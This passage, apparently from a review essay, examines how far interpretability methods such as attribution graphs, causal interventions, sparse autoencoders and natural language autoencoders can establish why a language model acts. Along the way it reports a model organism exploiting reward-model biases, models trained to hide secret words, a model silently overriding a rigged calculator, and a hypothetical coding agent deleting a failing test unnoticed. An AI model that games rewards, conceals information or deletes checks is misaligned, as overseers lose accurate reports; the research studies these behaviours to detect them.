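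To draw a graph for a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model. They copy Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, and add an "error node" for any part of an MLP's output that the transcoder misses. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

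The corrections also leave gaps in the explanation. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features marking the text after "(B)", but it did not explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer, a step that depended on attention. On a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as successes, but say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

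A transcoder can also misrepresent the steps a network takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an experiment on a small logical network whose workings were known. The transcoder represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps and still matched the network's behaviour. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this. In the Dallas case, this bias would be more likely to hide an intermediate step than to invent one, so it gives more reason to doubt the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" than the intermediate step "Texas".

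Testing on the original model corrects some of these errors, since a graph of another model can predict "Sacramento" without Haiku outputting it. But the features the researchers suppress and activate still come from the transcoder, as Šekrst and Geld point out. Some of the checks are also trivial, because the procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on features before that layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

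Ameisen and colleagues call their own validation very coarse. They usually altered whole groups of features, looked at the direction of the effect, and used the layer where the intervention had the greatest effect. In a more systematic check, they compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put the effects in the right order. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original model. The results were reasonably similar one layer later but differed much more in the layers after that.

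### The right name, and other prompts

Even a successful swap does not prove that "Texas" is the right name for the feature. Researchers often check a name by testing whether it predicts the feature's activity on new texts. Šekrst and Geld note that this test can't distinguish a name that describes what the feature does from one that describes something correlated with it. The second kind of name may stop predicting the feature's activity when the texts change.

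Addition gives an idea of how often researchers misname features, because they can check a feature on every possible problem. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that they had made many mistakes naming features from sample texts alone. For instance, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded more specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect naming to be much harder for features connected with refusal, because there are dozens of slightly different ones and no complete list of cases to check them against.

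A result on one prompt also does not show whether the model uses the same path on others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Someone who had found a "say during" feature on one prompt might reasonably have expected it to explain the other eleven.

### States the model would not reach by itself

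An intervention can put a model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, and the model may then work differently. Researchers first noticed this in 2022 and 2023 with ablation, when they removed one component and others sometimes took over its function. The output then hardly changed, so the removed component looked unimportant even though it normally did the job.

Patching along a single direction can cause the opposite mistake, as researchers showed in 2023. The direction may combine two parts. The first carries the relevant information, but later layers ignore it. Later layers would respond to a change in the second, but it stays constant on ordinary inputs. The patch takes a difference in the first part and writes it along the whole direction, which changes the second part too. The output then changes because the patch has activated a pathway that is normally inactive, but this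 can be mistaken for evidence that the model stores the information along that direction and uses it.

Researchers now have better safeguards, such as patching in both directions (disrupting a state in a normal run and restoring it in a disrupted one) and comparing the results with those of patches along random directions. Barez and colleagues also describe shared benchmarks, such as MIB and RAVEL, that test how well different methods locate the parts and features responsible for a behaviour. These checks don't guarantee that the altered state is a natural one. In the Dallas experiments, the researchers suppressed a group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original values. When they swapped in a place that was not a US state, they sometimes had to activate its features more strongly before the answer changed.

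Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026) that the problem is more serious than this. They studied how OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B adds three-digit numbers when it writes out its working. When they changed a number in the working, for example from 511 to 611, the next result changed to match only 39.3% of the time on average. At the final step, where the model just had to copy the sum, it gave the original answer about half the time.

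This seems to show that much of the written working plays no part in producing the answer, but the model might normally rely on its working and stop doing so when it detects an error. To test this, Kang and colleagues altered the number's activations at later layers, after an early check would have happened. The model mostly followed the altered number when the change was made in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept to the original when it was made in earlier or later layers. In another experiment, they changed the number in the text but forced the model to use attention patterns from undisturbed runs. As they had predicted, the model then relied more on the altered number.

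The same written step can therefore look decorative or essential depending on how the researcher intervenes. Kang and colleagues conclude that it may be very hard in general to confirm by experiment how a model works when nobody is interfering with it. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, since it comes from simple addition and the effect was strongest at a few steps of the working. Forcing attention patterns on a model is also an unnatural intervention. But they detected the distortion by disturbing the model in several ways and comparing the results, and other researchers could do the same before trusting any single intervention.

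### What each kind of study can support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose that researchers match their claims to their evidence using a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It separates three questions about cause and effect: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether the change would have made a difference in a particular case. Joshi and colleagues apply it to refusal:

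| Evidence | Question | A positive answer supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations go with refusal? | We can predict refusal from this layer. | The model computes refusal here. |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal on the prompts tested. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold against new attacks. |
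| Counterfactual | On this prompt, would the change have made the model refuse? | It would have done so on this run. | It would do so on other prompts. |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence. Loose wording may explain part of this result, since they sorted the claims by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without intending a causal claim. Researchers who favour a pragmatic approach might also reply that a method only needs to work on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on such tasks tells us little about new situations unless it rules out other internal explanations that would have succeeded equally well.

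Explaining a single action takes counterfactual evidence. For the coding agent that deleted a failing test, we want to know whether it would have deleted the file on that run if some state had been different. Such questions are hard in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. They are much easier to study in a language model, because anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with the same random choices and change a single state. The experimenter must still decide what to replace that state with and whether to let the rest of the model adjust. The addition experiments show that these decisions can change the answer to the counterfactual question.

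For complete step-by-step descriptions of a network there is a stricter standard. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out four axioms that researchers can check by counting failures on test inputs. They use one function to translate the network's activations into the symbols of the description, and another to translate back. Each axiom allows a failure rate of at most ε:

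1. After any number of steps from the start, the network and the description are in matching states.
2. Each step of the description, given the network's own preceding state, produces the right next state.
3. Replacing the network's first steps with those of the description leaves the final output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step does so too.

Errors can accumulate across steps, so checking each step separately is not enough. If each of 20 steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, the whole description could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues also criticise interchange intervention accuracy for comparing only outputs, without directly checking that the intermediate states correspond.

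Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on two small networks. One did modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The other classified logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables by whether they could be true, and was right on 99.76% of test formulas. It appeared to read in the clauses and then test different combinations of true and false for the variables. Researchers have no description this complete for a model like Haiku, whose graphs cover only fragments of its processing on single prompts. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as minimum requirements, and two rival descriptions could both satisfy them.

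### From a cause to a motive

In the Dallas example, "Texas" is a recalled fact rather than a motive. A better candidate for a motive comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit".

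The state had two of the marks of an aim, because it represented an outcome before the model acted and altering it changed the words the model chose to get there. So in a minimal sense, Haiku was aiming to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which may be a limit of their tools or of the model's planning. The experiment also doesn't show whether the plan served any further purpose, such as pleasing the reader.

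A second experiment shows how easily a successful intervention could suggest the wrong motive. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known hidden trait. This one exploited biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features connected with reward-model biases were active as it answered, and steering against them changed the answer to "vegetables".

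The bias features contributed to the answer "chocolate" but were not its main source. In the attribution graph, the path from them to "chocolate" was weak, and stronger paths ran from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs. The researchers suspect that training had also given the model a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up. The intervention therefore doesn't establish that the model said "chocolate" to please a reward model. The features might also represent only the fact that reward models favor chocolate, and not the aim of satisfying them. Telling the model that reward models now give chocolate lower scores could test this. If it was trying to please them, it should suggest something else, whereas a habit would probably persist.

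## Does the evidence single out one explanation?

The model that answered "chocolate" might have been trying to please a reward model or following a fixed habit. An experiment could tell these apart, but only once somebody had thought of the habit. A researcher who stops at the first explanation that passes her tests doesn't know how many others would also pass. If many would, she has not yet found the reason the model acted. Nobody can check all the candidates in a large network, so a group in Grenoble used networks small enough to search almost completely.

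### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An explanation had to name the logical steps that the network takes and the neurons that carry them out. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true but not both:

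(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

Another is to check whether either input is true without the other:

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

The team counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could follow.

They searched for explanations in both of the usual directions. First, they started from the network, ran every possible circuit by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit consistent with the activations, or 45,543 in all. Next, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms on this network, and both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

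The tests therefore did not settle which circuit produces the behavior, what that circuit computes, which algorithm the network follows, or where in the network that algorithm runs. Méloux and colleagues treated two explanations as rivals only if they had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way but differed in the steps or the neurons, so rough and detailed versions of the same account were not counted separately.

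It may be surprising that interventions do not eliminate all the algorithms but one. Suppose a tiny network decides whether an agent deletes a file. It receives three inputs, each 1 or 0: the file is out of date (x), no program uses it (y), and the programmer is away (z). Three hidden neurons copy the inputs, and the agent deletes the file if

x + y + z > 2.5

One possible algorithm first checks whether the file is clutter (x AND y), then deletes it if it is clutter and the programmer is away (z). Another first checks whether nobody will notice the deletion (y AND z), then deletes the file if nobody will notice and the file is out of date (x).

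To test the first algorithm, we match "clutter" with the first two neurons and swap their values together. Take a base input of 1, 0, 1 and a source input of 1, 1, 0, neither of which leads to a deletion. After the swap, the network has 1, 1 from the source and 1 from the base, so it deletes the file. The algorithm gives the same answer, since it now has clutter from the source and an absent programmer from the base. It agrees with the network on all 64 pairs of inputs. The second algorithm also agrees on all 64 if we match "nobody will notice" with the last two neurons and swap those. Both algorithms have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although they suggest different motives, tidiness and furtiveness, for a network that only adds three numbers.

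The number of rival explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit count is an undercount because they skipped the larger circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

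The number of explanations fell as the team made a network compute more logic gates at once, up to four, and then levelled off. Language models might therefore have fewer explanations too, since they do many things with the same parts. But in a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The team concedes that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show that it does.

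### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can run a search for circuits in a language model several times and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models in the open Pythia family, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each model had to copy a pattern, continuing a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. The researchers varied only the words in the task, drawing them from four bands, from rarer to more common, and from a mixed control set, with three fresh samples for each. Their search algorithm removed connections that made little difference to the output and kept the rest.

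The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Someone comparing the diagrams might have concluded that the model uses different mechanisms to copy rare and common words.

To test this, the researchers took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. The additions helped with the other bands 81–97% as much as with their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with their own. In the four larger models, replacing the activations for one band with those for another produced the expected word at least 94% of the time, and the connections present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

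The tests could also detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to recall one from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start. Six of these models used separate components for the two rules. In all six, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This is good evidence for the reply that rival explanations may be the same mechanism described several times. The explanation "the model copied the word that followed the earlier sequence" still holds after the comparison, but "these particular connections did it" does not. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that searches return different circuits and that several circuits are good enough, but they do not claim that the model itself has several independent pathways.

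They also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides the variety. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. Doing so raised the apparent accuracy of the shared connections by 22 to 85 percentage points.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make the stronger claim that one model does contain several mechanisms for the same task. They studied GPT-2, a small, older model, on sentences such as "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They searched for circuits that could complete these sentences with every other connection set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing connections from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were right every time but shared only 96 connections. Across twenty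 searches, just 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these mechanisms are all active when the model runs normally. But running a circuit alone shows what its connections can do, and they may contribute something else when the rest of the network is present. The circuits also share only 11 connections, yet those 11 by themselves gave the right name more than 90% of the time. When the team removed any two of a chosen three of them from the intact model, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 31%. The team responds that, after separating the sentences into two patterns by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each pattern that used none of the three. GPT-2 may well have more than one way to find the name, but those ways are much more alike than the small overlap between circuits suggests.

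### How many neurons does an answer depend on?

Researchers often support an explanation by altering a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

His first experiment tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. He measured how far the model's score for the right answer exceeded its score for the wrong one. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced this margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons passed the usual test. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the margin, because the neurons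 had nearly the same values whatever the question was. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relied on, and there was no sign that they carried any information about Paris. A researcher who had only zeroed the neurons could easily have misinterpreted their role.

The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but the model first has to identify Simba. Yavuz took activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and pasted them into 12 neurons. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while pasting into random neurons never did. Part of the effect was disruption, since activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer.

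The full group of 12 neurons was rarely necessary. In the Lion King case, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Often two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer, and this seemed to depend on how confident the model had been. Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was small, and in 4 of the 13 where it was large. Yavuz calls this exploratory, because he chose the dividing line between small and large margins after seeing some of the data, and the two sets contained different questions. He also searched only among the 12 neurons he had already selected, so there could be other alternatives outside that group.

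The pattern makes sense, because when two answers are nearly tied, many small changes can switch the model from one to the other. If the same holds for actions, it complicates investigations of rare misbehaviour. If an agent was almost equally likely to delete a file or leave it alone, any of a dozen small changes might have switched its choice, and a researcher who found one of them could mistake it for the decisive reason.

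### Features depend on how researchers look for them

A network's design fixes its neurons and connections, but the features a sparse autoencoder finds in it also depend on how researchers set up and train the autoencoder, which is a second network.

An explanation based on a sparse autoencoder depends partly on how many features the autoencoder may use. Suppose a model's activations for texts about contracts and texts about statutes have the same length and point in directions 60 degrees apart. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, an autoencoder with only one feature reconstructs them best with a direction halfway between them. This misses a quarter of each activation's squared length, since sin² 30° = 0.25. With two features, it can reproduce both activations exactly while still using only one feature per text. A larger autoencoder therefore tends to replace a "legal language" feature with separate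 features for contracts and statutes, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Neither version is wrong, but an explanation that cites "legal language" has no single counterpart in the larger autoencoder.

Because a sparse autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, two runs on the same model and the same texts can also produce different features. Barez and colleagues list both this instability and feature splitting among the method's failure modes.

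A claim about causes can hold up despite some of this variation. If suppressing "legal language" in one autoencoder has the same effect as suppressing both of its parts in another, the researcher has found the same influence twice. A claim about motives is more vulnerable because it depends on how the feature is labelled. A small autoencoder might have a feature for withholding information that is active when our coding agent deletes the failing test, while a larger one might divide that feature into "covering up a mistake" and "leaving out irrelevant detail". From the small autoencoder alone, the researcher can't tell which of these was active, though only "covering up a mistake" suggests that the agent was hiding something. She should at least train several autoencoders of different sizes, from different random starts, and check whether her explanation holds in all of them.

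### When the mapping does the work

A network may spread one variable of an algorithm over many neurons. To test whether the network implements the algorithm, researchers therefore often translate its activations into new coordinates, swap one of those coordinates, and translate the result back. They usually allow only linear translations, such as rotations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly.

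Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, provided that a few assumptions hold. The most important are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for every possible output, some activation at that layer would produce it. Roughly speaking, the translation can then carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network does not. It can identify both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer.

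They also showed that this can happen in practice. They used a flexible, non-linear translation to look in Pythia models for an algorithm that works out who received something. The algorithm matched perfectly even in models with random weights, which had not been trained and could not do the task.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that philosophers had already met this problem when asking what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. An early answer was that some mapping must exist between the system's states and the computation's steps. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, and many philosophers concluded that the rules about which mappings count had to be stricter. Geiger and colleagues think the best way to pursue these questions is to ask how a mapping generalises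 and what it predicts.

There is some evidence that restricting the test to linear translations helps. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible translation mostly failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training. They also found that linear translations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, which is more like what one would expect if the test was detecting something the model had learned. They admit they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument for linear translations.

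Linear translations can also produce false explanations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose one direction in its activations separates men from women but has no influence on the verb, while another controls the verb. A linear translation can combine the two into one coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" then changes the verb, which wrongly suggests that the model uses "are" for women. The team found such false features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear translations slightly more flexible than rotations.

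This could lead a researcher to attribute to a model a motive it doesn't have. The model may well have one direction that tracks whether anyone is watching and another that makes it more likely to delete files. If she trains a translation to find the rule "delete when nobody is watching", the translation could connect the two directions, and her interventions would appear to confirm a rule that she had supplied herself.

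### Which claims can be rescued?

The least demanding reply is that explanations don't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that if the purpose is to predict or control a model, any explanation that reliably allows this is good enough. An engineer who wants her agent to delete fewer files can suppress a state that leads to deletions without knowing whether it is the only one. This reply supports the modest causal claim that changing the state changes the behaviour in the cases tested, but it doesn't support a claim about motives. We usually want to know a motive in order to judge what the agent would do in cases nobody has tested, and those are the cases where rival motives would lead to different behaviour.

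Others hope stricter criteria will leave fewer rival explanations. Simplicity alone is not enough, since Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left several candidates. They also ask why one extra neuron should disqualify an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring researchers to account for all of the network's states and to show that whatever an explanation omits makes no difference. The other studies suggest further checks, such as replacing activations with realistic values as well as zeros, repeating the search, and trying the explanation on unfamiliar inputs. If an explanation passes all these tests, there are much stronger grounds for thinking it describes a cause, even if a few rivals remain.

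Two different motives could pass the same checks. In the three-input network, the "clutter" algorithm and the "nobody will notice" algorithm both match the network on every input and every swap. An interpretationist can say that the two algorithms describe the same pattern, so there is nothing left to dispute. A causal theorist would say that the network makes neither judgement, since it only adds up its inputs. On both views, it would be a mistake to claim that the agent deleted the file because nobody would notice.

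A real agent makes many decisions besides whether to delete one file, and these give researchers more evidence. A state that represents "nobody will notice" should also affect whether the agent reports an error or alters a log, while one that represents "this file is clutter" should affect whether it archives the file or leaves it out of a backup. If the agent deletes unused, outdated files just as readily when the programmer is watching, "nobody will notice" is a poor explanation of what it did, whatever circuit researchers have found.

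## Do tools that translate activations into words report what the model was doing?

To test whether an agent deleted a file because nobody would notice, a researcher first has to think of that explanation. Features and circuits give her limited help, because she has to name them herself. A verbalizer describes an activation for her and can do so in a whole sentence, such as "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'". A sentence like that looks much more like a reason than a list of features does.

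### Asking questions about an activation

The simplest verbalizer, Patchscopes, needs no training. A researcher runs the model under study, the *target*, on a text, records one activation, and pastes it into a copy of the model that is processing a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is". If the activation came from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the copy may continue with "Paris".

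The copy often fails because nobody trained it to receive activations this way. LatentQA adds that training. Researchers record activations from conversations in which the assistant was told to, say, talk like a pirate, then train the copy to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the right answers from the instructions. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended the training to about a million examples. The researchers added yes/no questions, such as whether a statement is true, and had the copy predict the words before or after the recorded position. They called the resulting models activation oracles and tested them on questions very different from those in training.

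However, the wording of a question can lead an oracle towards a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10%. The wordings included why the assistant had given its answer and whether it had acted out of ethical concern. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle confidently made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, also list made-up answers and vagueness among the main problems. They changed the training in four ways, which made the oracles more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

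### Explanations trained by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed it at Anthropic on the same principle as a sparse autoencoder, except that a short English text takes the place of the list of features. A verbalizer writes the text from an activation, and a second model, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The training has five parts:

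1. The researchers make two copies of the target. The verbalizer is a complete copy, and receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from.
2. They show Claude Opus 4.5 texts that break off at random points, and ask it what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Claude writes a summary of four or five points.
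3. In a *warm start*, the verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
4. In reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes its own explanations. Those from which the reconstructor builds a closer copy earn a higher reward, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write similar ones. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same explanations.
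5. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the way it wrote after the warm start.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the verbalizer is trained, in simplified form, to maximise

−‖h − ĥ‖² − β × drift

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The developers report success as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

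Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if always guessing h̄ gives an average error of 0.5 and using the explanations gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require an explanation to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. The warm start and the penalty keep the explanations in ordinary English, but they also pass on Claude's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt is leading, since it asks Claude to imagine what another model is processing. When an NLA describes an activation as a plan or an expectation, that wording may come from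 Claude.

### A rhyme, a language and a wrong sum

The developers applied NLAs to Claude Opus 4.6, partly to find out whether it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In each published case study, they checked the explanations using another method.

One experiment reused the couplet about the man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Lindsey and colleagues had used to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. At the end of the first line, the NLA's explanations of Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited an explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then steered the model with the difference at the end of the first line only. When the steering was strong enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the second line with "rabbit". The steering succeeded about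 half the time, and "mouse" and "house" were then about equally common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit therefore affected the planned rhyme, although adding a direction associated with "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan.

An experiment on rewards avoids this difficulty. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered the model to match, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered along a random direction. The edit did not mention odd numbers as the answer to give, so the effect is harder to explain as steering that made a particular word more likely. The original behaviour depended on small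 details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In the Russian example, the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed a mention of vodka, which had seemed an obvious trigger, to champagne. Across five such conversations, the explanations kept referring to the language of the coming reply and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected, and later found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

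That is impressive support for the NLA as a source of ideas, because the explanations led to a discovery outside the model. It doesn't settle why the model replied in Russian. The activation might have represented "this user is Russian", or only "the reply will be in Russian", and the faulty data could have produced either. To distinguish these, a researcher could ask the model, in the same conversation, to suggest a public holiday the user might be looking forward to. If the model believes the user is Russian, that should affect its suggestion even if it answers in English.

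In the last case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 beforehand and gone back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the model used the tool, and the earlier answer had a stronger influence than the tool's result.

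The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The timing makes this plausible, but the graph supports only the account of where 491 came from. A plan to deceive could have been present at a layer the NLA did not read.

### Is the verbalizer just reading the input?

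A verbalizer's explanation can be correct even if researchers learn nothing about the target model from it. If the activation carries enough of the input text, the verbalizer can recover that text and answer from it, as any reader could.

Li and colleagues tested this on a common benchmark of factual questions, such as what a country's currency is or which sport an athlete plays. They compared verbalizers with the same language model given only the input text and the question. With Llama 3, this baseline was right 64% of the time on average. A verbalizer trained by the LatentQA method also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%, even though it had one attempt for each layer of the model. With a second model, Ministral, the baseline beat both. The input is enough to do well on this benchmark, so the benchmark can't show whether a verbalizer has observer access.

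For a clearer test, they needed facts that the target had learned and the verbalizer had not. They invented people, gave each one six attributes, including a country and a favourite food, and trained the target on biographies and interviews of them. In the first of three versions, the attributes fitted what the names suggested. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they made up both the names and the attributes.

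On the country question, the trained verbalizer was right 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. The verbalizer had apparently guessed from the names and reported its guesses as facts the target had learned.

They then reversed the arrangement, training the verbalizer, but not the target, on the made-up facts. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, since the target had not learned the facts. The trained verbalizer scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of its correct answers could be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the verbalizer still gave answers that the target had never learned.

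The failure on shuffled and made-up facts is less clear evidence against verbalizers, because those facts may have been hard to read from the activations by any method. When Li and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on activations for an enlarged set of made-up people, it was only 18% to 38% accurate on new people.

In some later experiments, the tool's answer can't have come from the input text. Karvonen and colleagues studied models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word never appeared in the text, yet their oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On two of three kinds of secret, the oracle matched or beat the best methods that used only prompting.

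Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide an even better control in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained three copies of a model to conceal different words ("moon", "ship" and "snow"), gave all three the same text, and read their activations with an NLA made for the original model. At positions where the text was identical, the explanations contained the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Only the models' weights differed, so the information about the secret word must have come from the activations.

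An NLA can also reveal information that a model has registered but does not report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to work out a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it did better with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone. A researcher who only wants to identify the writer's native language could therefore use Opus 4.8 alone. But explaining Qwen's behaviour requires knowing whether Qwen had registered that language, which Opus 4.8 can't determine from the text.

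### Identifying a state and describing its role

A secret word is a piece of content, but a reason also requires a claim about what that content does. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction does not test such claims. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first is that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from those words alone. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not lower the score either, as long as the rebuilt activation ended up no further from the original.

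They argue that a description can identify something without explaining it. For example, "the Lone Star State" identifies Texas, but using that phrase to explain how a model got from Dallas to Austin doesn't show why Texas came up. The swap with California tested what Texas contributed to the answer, which a reconstruction score cannot do.

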